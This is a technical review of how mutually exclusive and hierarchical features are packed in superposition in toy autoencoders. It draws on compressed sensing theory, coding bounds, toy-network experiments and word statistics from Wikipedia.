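Token identity resembles the first case. Every position has exactly one current token and, except at the start, one previous token, so a few very large sets are nearly always active. Dog breeds are closer to the second case, since most texts don't mention dogs. The breeds also share the network with thousands of other sets, such as car makes, diseases and composers, and any one text uses only a few of these sets.

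### Typical inputs instead of all inputs

The quadratic cost comes from requiring every readout to be correct on every allowed input. As Shi and colleagues point out, average accuracy under a particular distribution of features can behave differently. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves how much this relaxes the requirement. For random directions and any combination of k features chosen without regard to those directions, all readouts are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

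m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

This is the version without noise, and it grows with k instead of k². Overlaps between random directions have random signs, so k of them typically add up to about √k times a single overlap. The input in step 4, where all k errors have the same sign, is possible but rare.

For the ten tokens, this formula gives about 5,900 dimensions if we allow readouts to fail on 1% of inputs. That is fewer than the 6,930 for separate subspaces, even though the formula doesn't use exclusivity.

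The two numbers are so close because putting the sets in separate subspaces does not reduce typical interference. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√m, so k active features produce interference of about √(k/m). If the network divides the space into k subspaces, only one overlap contributes to each readout, but each subspace has only m/k dimensions, so that overlap is also about √(k/m). The benefit of separating the sets is that the worst case becomes manageable, because only overlaps between siblings matter and they can't add up.

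The practical value of exclusivity therefore depends partly on how much rare failures matter. Vompa argues that reasoning may require unusual combinations of features, such as "Christmas in July". Vompa's formula covers these combinations only if the directions are random with respect to them. Training might place "Christmas" close to "December", and a readout of "December" could then fail on "Christmas in July".

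### A hierarchy of seven features

In a hierarchy, some features are always active together, because a beagle is also a dog and an animal. Take "animal", with the subtypes "dog" and "bird", and two subtypes of each: "beagle" and "poodle", "robin" and "owl". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings exclude each other. All features are graded, with strengths that vary independently. The toy autoencoder can recover them exactly in four dimensions:

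- animal (1, 0, 0, 0)
- dog (0, 1, 0, 0) and bird (0, −1, 0, 0)
- beagle (0, 0, 1, 0) and poodle (0, 0, −1, 0)
- robin (0, 0, 0, 1) and owl (0, 0, 0, −1)

If animal has strength 0.9, dog 0.7 and beagle 0.4, then h = (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0). The dot products for bird and poodle are −0.7 and −0.4, which the ReLU sets to zero. Those for robin and owl are already zero, and those for animal, dog and beagle equal their strengths.

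Exact recovery of these seven features requires at least four dimensions. As with a single set, the directions of two features must be at right angles if the features can be active together, and at least 90 degrees apart if they can't. "Animal" can be active together with each of the other six, so it needs its own dimension. The other six directions are all at least 90 degrees from one another, and at most 2m such directions fit in m dimensions, so they need at least three more dimensions.

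Seven features that all excluded each other would also need four dimensions, so allowing up to three to be active at once requires no extra dimensions here. The same is true of larger trees in which every parent has two children. Such a tree with n features needs (n + 1)/2 dimensions, or 512 for 1,023 features in ten levels.

At full strength, a dog of no particular breed gives the activation vector (1, 1, 0, 0) and a bird gives (1, −1, 0, 0). These vectors are at right angles, and they become an antipodal pair only when we subtract the part that all animals share.

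Dropping each rule in turn shows which one reduces the number of dimensions needed. Without the sibling rule, a picture may contain both a dog and a bird. Without the parent rule, "beagle" may be active when "dog" is not, and "beagle" and "robin" may even be active together.

| Rules that hold | Allowed combinations | Bits (log₂) | Dimensions for exact graded recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 128 | 7 | 7 |
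| parent rule only | 26 | 4.7 | 7 |
| sibling rule only | 54 | 5.75 | 4 |
| both | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The parent rule excludes more combinations than the sibling rule, but it saves no dimensions. It still allows all seven features to be active together, so their directions must all be at right angles to each other. The sibling rule alone reduces the number of dimensions from seven to four, because the same three antipodal pairs work without the parent rule.

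If the features are binary and the network only has to detect which ones are on, two dimensions are enough for any such hierarchy. With both rules, each allowed combination consists of one feature and everything above it. The seven combinations and the empty one can be the corners of a polygon, in the order empty, animal, dog, beagle, poodle, bird, robin, owl. The combinations that include a given feature are then next to each other, so a straight line can separate them from the rest. "Dog", for instance, is active at the third, fourth and fifth corners. Each feature's direction is the step from its parent's corner to its own, with the empty combination at zero. This requires separate reading weights, and the margins shrink as the tree grows, as they do for the circle of binary features.

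### A shared parent makes siblings co-occur

Exclusivity hardly matters for two unrelated rare features, but siblings are different, since they depend on the same parent.

Suppose a parent is active on 1% of inputs, and each of its four children is active on 25% of those, or 0.25% of all inputs. If the children are independent of each other when the parent is active, a given pair of them is active together on 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.25 of inputs, or 625 in a million. Two fully independent features with the same frequency would be active together on 0.0025 × 0.0025 of inputs, or about 6 in a million, so sharing a parent makes siblings co-occur 100 times as often.

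In general, a parent with frequency q makes its children co-occur 1/q times as often as independent concepts with the same frequencies would. Rarer parents therefore increase co-occurrence more, unless their children exclude each other.

This changes the value of exclusivity for an antipodal pair of binary features, which fails only when both features are active. If each child is active on a fraction r of the inputs where its parent is active, the pair leaves a fraction r/(1 − qr) of the variance unexplained, which is close to r for any q.

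| Two siblings with frequency 0.25% | Both active, per million inputs | Correlation | Variance lost by an antipodal pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fully independent | 6.25 | 0 | 0.25% |
| independent given the parent | 625 | 0.25 | 25% |
| exclusive | 0 | −0.0025 | 0 |

Exclusivity reduces the variance by 0.25% compared with full independence, and by 25% compared with siblings that share a parent but don't exclude each other. The second comparison is usually more relevant for concepts in a hierarchy, because sharing a parent is no reason to expect concepts to be fully independent.

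The gain per pair is smaller in larger sets. If a parent has a hundred children, each active on 1% of the parent's inputs, an antipodal pair loses only about 1% without exclusivity.

### The parent rule and the sibling rule in compressed sensing

Compressed sensing has a well-developed theory for trees. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) applies it to wavelet coefficients, which describe how a signal changes at each place and scale. Each coefficient has two children, which cover the two halves of its stretch of the signal at a finer scale. A sudden jump in the signal produces large coefficients at every scale, so the large coefficients tend to form a connected tree that starts at the root. In the terms used here, coefficients are features and measurements are dimensions. A feature can be active only if its parent is, but two siblings can be active together.

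Baraniuk and colleagues rely on a theorem by Blumensath and Davies, which relates the number of dimensions to the number of allowed combinations. If P combinations of k graded features are allowed, a random matrix keeps them distinguishable with high probability when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times

ln(2P) + k ln(12/δ)

plus a term that depends only on the permitted chance of failure. Here δ is the amount by which compression may distort squared lengths. For arbitrary combinations, P is about (en/k)^k, which gives the usual k·log(n/k). For connected trees, P is at most (2e)^k/(k + 1). This doesn't depend on n, so the number of dimensions is on the order of k.

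Their experiments show the same difference. With piecewise polynomial signals of length 1,024, an algorithm that uses the tree recovers the signal almost perfectly from 3k measurements, while the standard version needs 5k. Each doubling of the signal's length adds about k measurements for the standard version and none for the tree version.

The theorem also lets us separate the two rules, since each affects only P. The example here is the tree of 1,023 features in ten levels, with exactly ten features active. The last column uses δ = 0.1 and omits the term for the chance of failure.

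| Rules that hold | Allowed combinations | Bits (log₂) | Dimensions guaranteed to suffice, relative to no rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 3.3 × 10²³ | 78.13 | 100% |
| sibling rule only | 3.2 × 10²³ | 78.07 | 99.96% |
| parent rule only | 16,796 | 14.0 | 57% |
| both | 512 | 9 | 53% |

(The third count is a Catalan number, which *Forest Sparsity for Multi-channel Compressive Sensing* (2012) also uses to count small subtrees.)

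Nearly all of the saving comes from the parent rule. On its own, the sibling rule excludes only about 4% of combinations, because ten features picked at random from 1,023 seldom include two siblings. The parent rule forces the active features close together, so 97% of the combinations it allows contain siblings. Adding the sibling rule excludes these and leaves only the 512 paths from the root to the bottom level. Even so, it lowers the number of dimensions by only about 6%, because most of the remaining dimensions are needed to store ten graded strengths.

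Roth, Kliesch and colleagues (2016), in *Reliable recovery of hierarchically sparse signals and application in machine-type communications*, reach a result that fits this pattern. Their signals have N blocks of b entries. At most s blocks are active, with at most σ nonzero entries in each. For random measurements, the main terms of their bound are

s ln(eN/s) + sσ ln(eb/σ)

Without the block structure, the bound for sσ active entries would be sσ ln(eNb/(sσ)). The structured bound is lower by s(σ − 1) ln(N/s) − s, so the saving grows with the number of siblings that are active together. In the exclusive case, σ = 1, the structured bound is higher by s because it bounds the number of combinations less tightly. Here, too, the benefit comes from knowing that active features cluster in a few blocks, and exclusivity prevents that clustering.

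In the toy autoencoder, however, the sibling rule saved three of seven dimensions and the parent rule saved none. The difference comes from the decoder. The algorithms in these two papers alternate between estimating the features and discarding combinations that the rules forbid, so every forbidden combination makes their task easier. The autoencoder's fixed readout can't use the fact that "dog" is off to rule out "beagle". It benefits only if a rule prevents interfering features from being active at the same time, which the sibling rule does directly.

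Allowing small errors doesn't make the parent rule much more useful to linear readouts. In a hierarchy with two levels, any k/2 subtypes can be active along with their parents, for at most k active features in total. The bound of Garg and colleagues therefore still applies to the subtypes with k/2 in place of k, so the parent rule reduces the bound by a factor of only about four.

### Codes with one active feature in every set

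The codes of Barron and Joseph have the sibling rule without the parent rule, as they use exactly one vector from every list. They also show how far a decoder could go if it were not limited to linear readouts, even with noise. If the signal's power is v times that of the noise, a channel can carry at most

C = ½ log₂(1 + v)

bits per dimension. Barron and Joseph prove that their codes work at any rate below this limit if they are long enough. The decoder compares the received vector with every allowed sum and picks the closest one.

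At v = 20, the limit is 2.2 bits per dimension. The ten tokens from the earlier example carry 156 bits, so they would need at least 71 dimensions. Any ten of the 500,000 features would carry 168 bits and need at least 76. With the best possible decoder, exclusivity therefore saves about five dimensions. (Codes this short would need somewhat more than the minimum in both cases.)

The vectors in these codes are random and use all the dimensions, so vectors from different lists overlap and no list has its own subspace. Efficient storage therefore doesn't require separate subspaces, though they are useful for linear readouts.

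Comparing the received vector with all 50,000¹⁰ sums is impossible in practice. Joseph and Barron (2012), in *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability for R < C*, analyze a stepwise decoder. It takes the dot product of the received vector with every vector in the dictionary, accepts the vectors whose dot product exceeds a threshold, subtracts them and repeats with what is left. If all active vectors have the same strength, the decoder works only up to a rate of ½·v/(1 + v) in natural units, which is 0.69 bits per dimension at v = 20. The ten tokens would then need at least 227 dimensions. To get close to the limit C, the sender has to make some lists stronger than others, so that the decoder can identify the strong ones first and remove their interference before it reads the weak ones.

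Barron and Joseph choose one vector per list to make the code simpler to build and analyze, not to increase capacity. They note that allowing any combination of vectors would need a smaller dictionary for the same number of messages.

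## Experiments with small networks trained on features that never co-occur

The theory describes the best possible arrangements, but training may not find them. Several researchers have therefore trained toy autoencoders on exclusive features. The networks place these features in opposite or strongly overlapping directions, and they store more of them than they could recover exactly. It is less clear how much of this comes from exclusivity, because no published experiment appears to compare exclusive features with independent ones that are equally frequent and have the same number of dimensions.

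### Pairs that never or always occur together

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on their anticorrelated sets, in which either one randomly chosen member is active or none is. For comparison, they used correlated sets, in which the members are either all inactive or all active, each active member having its own random strength between 0 and 1.

With two anticorrelated sets of two features each, training put the two members of each set in opposite directions. With two correlated sets of two, it put the members of each set at right angles, so that they didn't interfere. With three correlated sets of two, there wasn't enough room for this, so training put the members of each set next to each other on a hexagon. When the features became more frequent, the two members of a set merged into one direction that represented both. No sets merged when they were active on 5% of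 inputs or less, and all three had merged by about 25%.

A larger network with ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features gave a similar result. The feature directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlaps were between features of different sets.

A small calculation explains why co-occurrence matters so much. Take two graded features that have to share one dimension. Each is active on a fraction p of inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1, and c is the probability that one is active when the other is. Without biases for the shared features, the network has three simple options:

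- It can drop one feature and output that feature's average instead, which costs p/3 − p²/4, the variance of the dropped feature.
- It can merge them, so that both outputs are half the sum of the two strengths. This costs p(4 − 3c)/12.
- It can put them in opposite directions. Errors then occur only when both are active, and each output is off by the weaker of the two strengths. This costs pc/3.

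*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same comparison between dropping a feature and placing it opposite another to show that some superposition always lowers the loss when features are rare and independent. The table lists the loss for all three options at p = 5%, as a share of the two features' combined variance.

| How the two features occur | Drop one | Merge them | Opposite directions |
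| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always together (c = 1) | 50% | 13% | 52% |
| independently (c = 0.05) | 50% | 50% | 2.6% |
| never together (c = 0) | 50% | 52% | 0% |

Opposite directions are the best option when p and c are both below 4/7, or about 57%. The trained networks follow this pattern, with features that always occur together merging when space runs out and mutually exclusive features pointing in opposite directions.

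These runs show which arrangement the networks learn, but they don't measure a gain in capacity. Independent features also form antipodal pairs when they are sparse enough, so four of them fit into two dimensions too. Four features can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and the division that pairs mutually exclusive features has no error. In the table, the benefit of choosing that division is 2.6% of the variance for features with a frequency of 5%.

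*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measures how strongly correlations determine the arrangement of features. For each kind of correlation, the experimenters trained ten networks from different random starts and checked whether the angles between classes were similar across networks. With six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between networks was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.92 for inputs with a global pattern of correlations. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the values were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80, so pairwise correlations had much less influence in the larger networks. This experiment, too, examines which features share space rather than how many fit.

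Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features don't form a hexagon in two dimensions. For six features of which exactly one is active on each input, however, the hexagon had the lowest error of the arrangements that Chen and colleagues compared. This would be a gain of one feature over the usual pentagon, but it isn't clear evidence that exclusivity adds capacity, because the two cases differ in other ways too. If six independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, about 97% of the inputs with any active feature have only one. The network then minimizes almost the same error as it would for exclusive features, so the hexagon should be a good solution for both. The hexagon may not have appeared for independent features because training in two dimensions often ends at a solution that isn't the best one, as Elhage and colleagues also found.

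### Groups of exclusive features

Huang and Hahn trained toy autoencoders on larger groups of mutually exclusive features. In their main example, a network with 12 dimensions represents 40 features, split into two groups of 20. Each group is inactive on 25% of inputs, independently of the other group. On the remaining 75%, one random member is active with a strength between 0 and 1. The trained network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. Features from the same group overlapped but were at right angles to those from the other group.

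The network stored all 40 features with small errors, although at most 24 graded features can be recovered exactly from 12 dimensions. Exact recovery requires features from different groups to be perpendicular, because they can be active together. A network that recovered 24 features exactly and ignored the other 16 would lose 40% of the variance, while the trained network lost about a seventh of that.

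In an appendix, Huang and Hahn vary the size, number and frequency of the groups. The exact-recovery column was calculated for this report from the limit of two features per dimension.

| Group sizes | Dimensions | How often each group is active | Features that fit exactly | Variance unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 100% | 24 of 40 | 2.8% |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 75% | 24 of 40 | 5.9% |
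| 20, 20 | 12 | 50% | 24 of 40 | 2.8% |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 25% | 24 of 40 | 3.5% |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 75% | 20 of 40 | 16.6% |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 75% | 24 of 40 | 6.6% |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 75% | 32 of 40 | 1.6% |
| 80, 80 | 32 | 75% | 64 of 160 | 2.5% |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 75% | 128 of 400 | 3.3% |

The main example is an outlier among the four runs with two groups of 20. Its error is about twice that of the runs in which the groups were active more often or less often. Huang and Hahn found that each of its groups occupied only five dimensions, leaving two of the twelve unused. Training probably stopped at a poor solution, so the network can probably do better than 5.9%.

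The groups get separate subspaces only if they are often active together and the network has enough dimensions. When each group was active on 25% of inputs, both were active on only about 6%, and features from different groups began to overlap slightly. With four groups in ten dimensions, the two groups of 15 shared a subspace. Each feature in those groups was active on 5% of inputs, compared with 15% for each feature in the groups of five, so errors on it added less to the total loss. With 16 dimensions, the network had room to make some features within a group perpendicular as well.

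The largest network represents 400 features in 64 dimensions, or about six per dimension, with 3.3% of the variance unexplained. That is three times as many features as the exact limit allows, but it doesn't measure how much exclusivity contributes, because all nine runs use exclusive groups. Independent features with the same frequencies might also fit well.

### Is exclusivity more fundamental than sparsity?

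Huang and Hahn suspect that exclusivity is more fundamental than sparsity because information is lost when overlapping features are active together, and sparsity only makes this less likely.

The calculation for two features supports part of this, since it shows that how often features occur together matters separately from how often each occurs. All three rows of its table have the same sparsity, but representing the features as opposite directions loses 52% of the variance in one row and none in another. Rare features that always occur together are therefore bad candidates for opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues confirmed in trained networks using correlated sets of features.

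Networks also readily store rare features in superposition when the features are independent rather than mutually exclusive, so "low co-occurrence" would be a more accurate name for the condition.

Huang and Hahn's runs can't separate the two explanations either, because members of a large exclusive group are always sparse. If at most one of b features is active at a time, their average frequency is at most 1/b. Even when a group of 20 was active on every input, each member was active on only 5% of inputs. The most frequent features in any of the nine runs were in groups of five, and they were active on 15% of inputs.

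A stricter test would use exclusive pairs in which one member is always active, so that each feature is active 50% of the time. An antipodal pair recovers such features perfectly. If the features were independent at the same frequency, the pair would lose 40% of their variance, only slightly less than the 50% lost by dropping one of them. Exclusivity should matter most in this case, which is the opposite of the large groups of rare features that Huang and Hahn have in mind.

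### Memorized training examples

Some trained networks have stored far more than five items in two dimensions, but the items were training examples rather than ordinary features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy autoencoder on small, fixed data sets, with every example rescaled to length 1. Each example had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.1%, so a typical example had about ten active.

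When the network had two dimensions and was trained on a small data set of T examples, the directions of the 10,000 features looked disorderly, but the activation vectors of the T examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had memorized individual examples instead of learning the features that made them up. With several thousand examples or more, it learned five of the features, whose directions formed a pentagon, and mostly did not represent the rest.

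A memorized example behaves like an exclusive binary feature. The network processes one example at a time, so no two are active together, and the rescaling gives all of them the same strength. Only about 1% of pairs of examples share an active feature, so examples are almost perpendicular before compression. Henighan and colleagues note that the network can memorize any number of perpendicular examples of equal length if its numbers have unlimited precision. It does this with the same kind of code as the circle for exclusive binary features.

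Training still produced a regular polygon with up to roughly 700 examples. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that the polygon broke down at around 100 examples and could not explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn found similar arrangements with a tenth as many features and less sparse data.

For the larger data sets, the polygons were probably too small for the network to recover every example exactly, even though the examples were evenly spaced. Exact recovery requires a radius of at least 6.8 for 30 examples and about 158 for 700, but the trained networks' activation vectors were longest at around 30 examples and became shorter for larger data sets. The training also included weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

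The difference between the hundreds of memorized examples and the five ordinary features can't be attributed to exclusivity alone, because memorized examples also have a fixed strength and each makes up only 1/T of the data. According to the theory for two dimensions, exact recovery of an unlimited number of features requires both exclusivity and fixed strength.

In one of his extensions, Jermyn trained a network on a data set of 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times. The network memorized that example and stored it alongside four ordinary features, suppressing the fifth, so the memorized example took up a whole place in the pentagon.

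### How the count depends on the loss function

All these networks minimize the squared error over every output, which penalizes them whenever an inactive feature appears to be active. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed this penalty and stored dozens of graded features in two dimensions without a ReLU.

Roe and Goldstein's network has 100 features. On each input, one of them is the target, with a strength between 0 and 1. Each of the others is present with a fixed probability, at a strength of at most 0.1. The loss counts only the error on the target's output. To test the network, they activated one feature at a time and checked whether its own output was the largest. In the run they show, 31 of the 100 features passed this test, although more than 99% of training inputs contained at least one feature besides the target. When other features were present less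 often, the number of features that passed easily exceeded 50.

The test is much easier to pass than exact recovery. If 100 directions of equal length are evenly spaced on a circle, each feature produces the largest output for itself, even though its neighbors' outputs are 99.8% as large. This small margin makes the result fragile, because a feature fails the test if a neighbor's direction is only 0.2% longer than its own. Roe and Goldstein found that such differences in length caused the failures in the trained network.

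The modified loss leaves out alternating interference and counts only the effect of other active features on the target. Exclusive features have no such effect, so the loss no longer limits how many of them a network can have. If the target is always the only active feature, a network could give all 100 features the same direction and length and still have a loss of zero. It would reproduce the target's strength perfectly without encoding which feature it was.

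A commenter on the post raised a similar objection, saying that researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had tried similar loss functions and always found that ignoring inactive features made the task unrealistically easy. Roe and Goldstein reply that real networks may have effective ways to handle a lot of interference. They also point out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, uses only the probability of the correct answer. But that probability depends on all the other outputs, so cross-entropy still penalizes a network that confuses features.

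Two dimensions can hold four, six, dozens or an unlimited number of mutually exclusive features, depending on what counts as an error. Any measurement of the gain from exclusivity therefore has to use the same loss and the same test for exclusive features and features that can co-occur.

### Comparing features with equal frequencies

Guo and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They trained toy autoencoders on 10,000 graded features and varied only how much the number of active features fluctuated between inputs. In every condition, each feature was active on 0.2% of inputs, so 20 were active on average. At one extreme, every input had exactly 20 active features, chosen at random. In the middle, the features were independent. At the other extreme, some inputs had many more active features than others.

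The network did better when the number of active features fluctuated less. Guo and colleagues define the critical width as the smallest number of dimensions at which the network represents every feature. It was lowest when exactly 20 features were active, and it rose as the number fluctuated more. Above the critical width, the error rose roughly in proportion to the variance of the number of active features. In the leading terms of their approximation, the error for independent features is about 8% higher than the error for exactly 20. Below the critical width, the fluctuations made little difference, because most of the error came from features that the network ignored.

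When exactly 20 features are active, each active feature makes all the others slightly less likely. This negative correlation is spread evenly over all pairs, so any two features can still occur together. If the 10,000 features instead formed 20 sibling sets of 500, with one member of each set always active, every input would also have exactly 20 active features and 190 pairs of active features. (Independent features have 200 such pairs on average.) But siblings would never be active together, so the network could let them overlap without simultaneous interference between them. The experiment doesn't include this case, so the 8% doesn't measure how much it would help.

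Newer work with tree-structured data doesn't show how a network would arrange a hierarchy itself, because it tests whether sparse autoencoders can find feature directions that the experimenters chose in advance. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), child features are active only if their parent is, and siblings exclude each other. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) discusses several data sets of this kind.

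A direct test could reuse the sizes of Huang and Hahn's main example, with 40 graded features and 12 dimensions, and train the same network on three data sets:

| | Exclusive groups | Same number active, any features | Independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of each feature | 3.75% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Average number of active features | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average number of active pairs | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
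| Inputs with three or more active features | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Inputs with two active features from the same group | 0% | 27% | 31% |

The exclusive data are those of Huang and Hahn. The data in the middle column have the same distribution of the number of active features (none on 6.25% of inputs, one on 37.5% and two on 56.25%), but the active features are drawn from all 40. Comparing this column with the independent features shows the benefit of having fewer features active at once. The difference between this column and the exclusive groups is the benefit of particular features never occurring together, which is the part that siblings add.

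The experimenter would train each version at many widths and record the smallest width that keeps the unexplained variance below, say, 5%. The difference between the smallest widths for two data sets is the gain in dimensions. Shi and colleagues propose a related measure, the packing degree. It is the number of overlapping features that a decoder can recover within a tolerance, divided by the number of dimensions. Measuring it would also show whether a low average error hides a few features that the network has dropped. Each setting needs several random starts, since a single run can end at a poor solution, as Huang and Hahn's main example probably did.

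Memorized examples are both mutually exclusive and fixed in strength, and repeating the experiment with binary features would separate the effects of these two properties. Varying how often the groups are active would test the prediction that exclusivity matters little for rarely active groups. A fourth data set would help in studying concepts in a hierarchy. Each group would be active on 75% of inputs, and each member of an active group would be active with probability 5%, independently of the others. Each feature would again be active on 3.75% of inputs, but features in the same group would share a parent without excluding each other.

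## Experiments with word statistics from real text, where siblings often appear together

The experimenters in the previous section built their data so that exclusive features never occurred together. In real text, concepts that are siblings by meaning often appear side by side. Prieto and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on the words found in chunks of Wikipedia articles. These networks also often gave siblings overlapping directions, but co-occurrence explains that overlap better than exclusivity does.

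### From articles to lists of words

The text comes from WikiText-103, which has 28,475 Wikipedia articles and about 103 million tokens, according to Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset*. For each sample, Prieto and colleagues take 20 consecutive lines and record which words from a vocabulary of 10,000 occur in them. A line is usually a paragraph, but headings and blank lines count too. The sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, without word order or counts. The toy autoencoder compresses and reconstructs this list, so its features are the words.

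Hugging Face, which hosts the data set, lists 1,801,350 training lines, so an average line has about 57 tokens and a sample about 1,150, roughly a third of an article. Prieto and colleagues use 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation. These add up to 1,801,331, which is 19 fewer than the number of lines. A 20-line window that moves forward one line at a time produces exactly that many samples, so neighboring samples share 19 of their 20 lines. If the split was random, nearly every validation sample has a near-copy in the training data, and the validation scores are weak evidence of how well the networks handle new text.

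A third of an article is long enough to mention several siblings. An article about a football season names many months, while one about a chemical element may name none. The months share a parent, roughly "this passage gives dates", so they appear together more often than independent words would. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (2025) found that antonyms also appear together more often than chance predicts, and that this tendency is stronger than for word pairs in other relations. When antonyms do appear together, they are on average within 18 words of each other.

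### Constructive interference

So far, the interference added to a feature's own signal, |w_i|² x_i, has only caused errors. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can also help reconstruct a word, if the features that overlap with the word tend to be active at the same time as it. They call this constructive interference.

An idealized case makes the mechanism exact. Suppose the n features are so strongly correlated that all inputs lie in an m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of possible inputs. Let the m rows of W be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this subspace. Then WᵀW projects any input onto the subspace, and since the inputs already lie there, WᵀWx = x. The network needs neither a bias nor a ReLU. Output i equals x_i, of which the signal contributes |w_i|² x_i, so the interference must be

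(1 − |w_i|²) x_i

The interference is a fixed multiple of the signal. It is zero whenever the feature is absent, however many overlapping features are active.

For example, suppose the 10,000 words fall into 200 topics of 50 words, and the words of a topic always appear together. A network with 200 dimensions can give each topic its own dimension and represent each word as a vector of length 1/√50 along its topic's dimension. When a topic appears, each of its words contributes 0.02 to its own output, and the other 49 words contribute the remaining 0.98.

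This solution also has small weights. The squared lengths of all feature directions add up to the sum of the squared entries of W, which is m because W has m rows of length 1. A network that uses a ReLU to remove interference has to reconstruct each word even when none of its usual companions are present. That requires |w_i|² + b_i = 1 with a bias b_i ≤ 0, so each squared length is at least 1 and the total is at least n. In the example, the total is 200 for this solution and at least 10,000 for the ReLU network. Weight decay penalizes this total, so it favors constructive interference.

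The saving comes from redundancy in the data. In the example, the network reconstructs 10,000 words, but the input contains only 200 independent facts, one per topic. If one word appeared alone, the network would output 0.02 for it and for each of the 49 absent words in its topic.

Constructive interference extends a pattern Elhage and colleagues had noticed, in which correlated features sometimes merged into one. They compared this to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. A linear autoencoder learns the same subspace as PCA. Prieto and colleagues' networks have a ReLU, but they behave partly like linear networks when dimensions are scarce.

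### Twelve synthetic months

A small experiment shows when a network switches from one mechanism to the other. Prieto and colleagues generate samples with 12 binary features that stand for the months. Each sample has a position in the year, and each month is active with a probability that depends on its distance from that position. With the default settings they list, the month at the sample's position is active 95% of the time and the months next to it 91%. Months two, three and four steps away are active 62%, 12% and 1% of the time. On average, 4.3 months are active per sample.

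Neighboring months are therefore positively correlated. Two neighbors are both active on about 25% of inputs, compared with 13% if they were independent. Opposite months, such as January and July, are both active on only 0.5% of inputs, so they are nearly exclusive.

With two dimensions, the network arranges the 12 features in a circle, in calendar order. With six to ten dimensions, it uses antipodal pairs instead, the arrangement that networks also learn for strictly exclusive features. The same probabilities suggest why the change comes at about six dimensions:

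| Code | Dimensions | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| circle in calendar order (the best linear code) | 2 | 65% |
| best linear code | 6 | 83% |
| opposite months as antipodal pairs, with a ReLU | 6 | 98% |
| the same pairs, if all months were independent | 6 | 44% |

(These figures ignore a slight random blur in each sample's position.)

Twelve features form six pairs, which need six dimensions. With fewer, the network cannot give every pair its own dimension, and the circle captures the largest part of the variance. With six or more, pairs of opposite months recover almost everything. The last row shows how much this depends on near-exclusivity, since pairing would fail if features this frequent were independent.

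Prieto and colleagues repeated the run with features arranged along a figure of eight and on a sphere. In all three cases, the overlaps between features resembled those of a linear autoencoder with two and three dimensions, but not with more, where each feature overlapped with only a few others.

In the same data set, features share dimensions with the features they co-occur with when compression is tight. When more dimensions are available, they can instead share with mutually exclusive features, which loses much less information.

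### Clusters and months in Wikipedia text

On the Wikipedia samples, a network with 200 dimensions groups words by meaning. Prieto and colleagues show this with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep neighbors close. Verbs, proper names and sports terms form separate clusters, and the science cluster divides into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. At 800 dimensions the clusters are weaker, but training with weight decay restores them, as the argument about weight size predicts. This evidence is mostly visual, though two other projection methods gave similar pictures.

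When Prieto and colleagues kept only the words that the network reconstructs badly, those with less than 30% of their variance explained, the words still grouped by meaning. The network may encode that a passage is about medicine (the parent) but lose most of the information about which medical words it contains (the siblings). A tight cluster of siblings can therefore mean that the network lacks room to represent them individually, rather than that it packs them efficiently.

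The network reconstructs some words well only when related words appear with them. It explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames on validation samples, but the reconstruction almost completely fails when "Beatles" is the only word in the input. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", interference from other words brings the output closer to the correct value. "Christmas" is more frequent and has a longer direction, but alone it produces an output of only 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" supply much of the rest. When the usual context appears without the word itself, a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal.

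The learned feature directions for the months form a circle here as well, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they appear with. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the two main directions of variation in the data already place the months in a circle.

The circle is only a two-dimensional view of the months, so it doesn't show that 12 siblings fit into a plane. A linear decoder explains 98% of the months' variance, although no two month directions are at right angles. It could not do this from two dimensions unless the months occurred in very few combinations. For the synthetic months, a linear decoder would need all 12 dimensions to reach 98%. The real months are correlated differently, but there too, a linear decoder can use fewer dimensions only to the extent that some months are predictable from others.

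As the network gets more dimensions, the month directions move toward right angles. The first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, keep their ordered structure until the network is larger. The synthetic months formed antipodal pairs when the network had enough dimensions, but the real months don't, apparently because a passage that mentions January often mentions July too. Putting them in opposite directions would cause frequent errors.

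Prieto and colleagues also counted the words that one network with 800 dimensions represents, using a recovery threshold of 0.5. They found 522 words, the most frequent ones, in superposition that a linear decoder can read, and 4,073 that require the ReLU. Together these make 4,595 words, or almost six per dimension. The other 5,405 words are in neither group. This ratio measures how well the network compresses real word statistics. Correlations, sparsity and unequal frequencies all contribute to it, so it does not isolate any gain from exclusivity.

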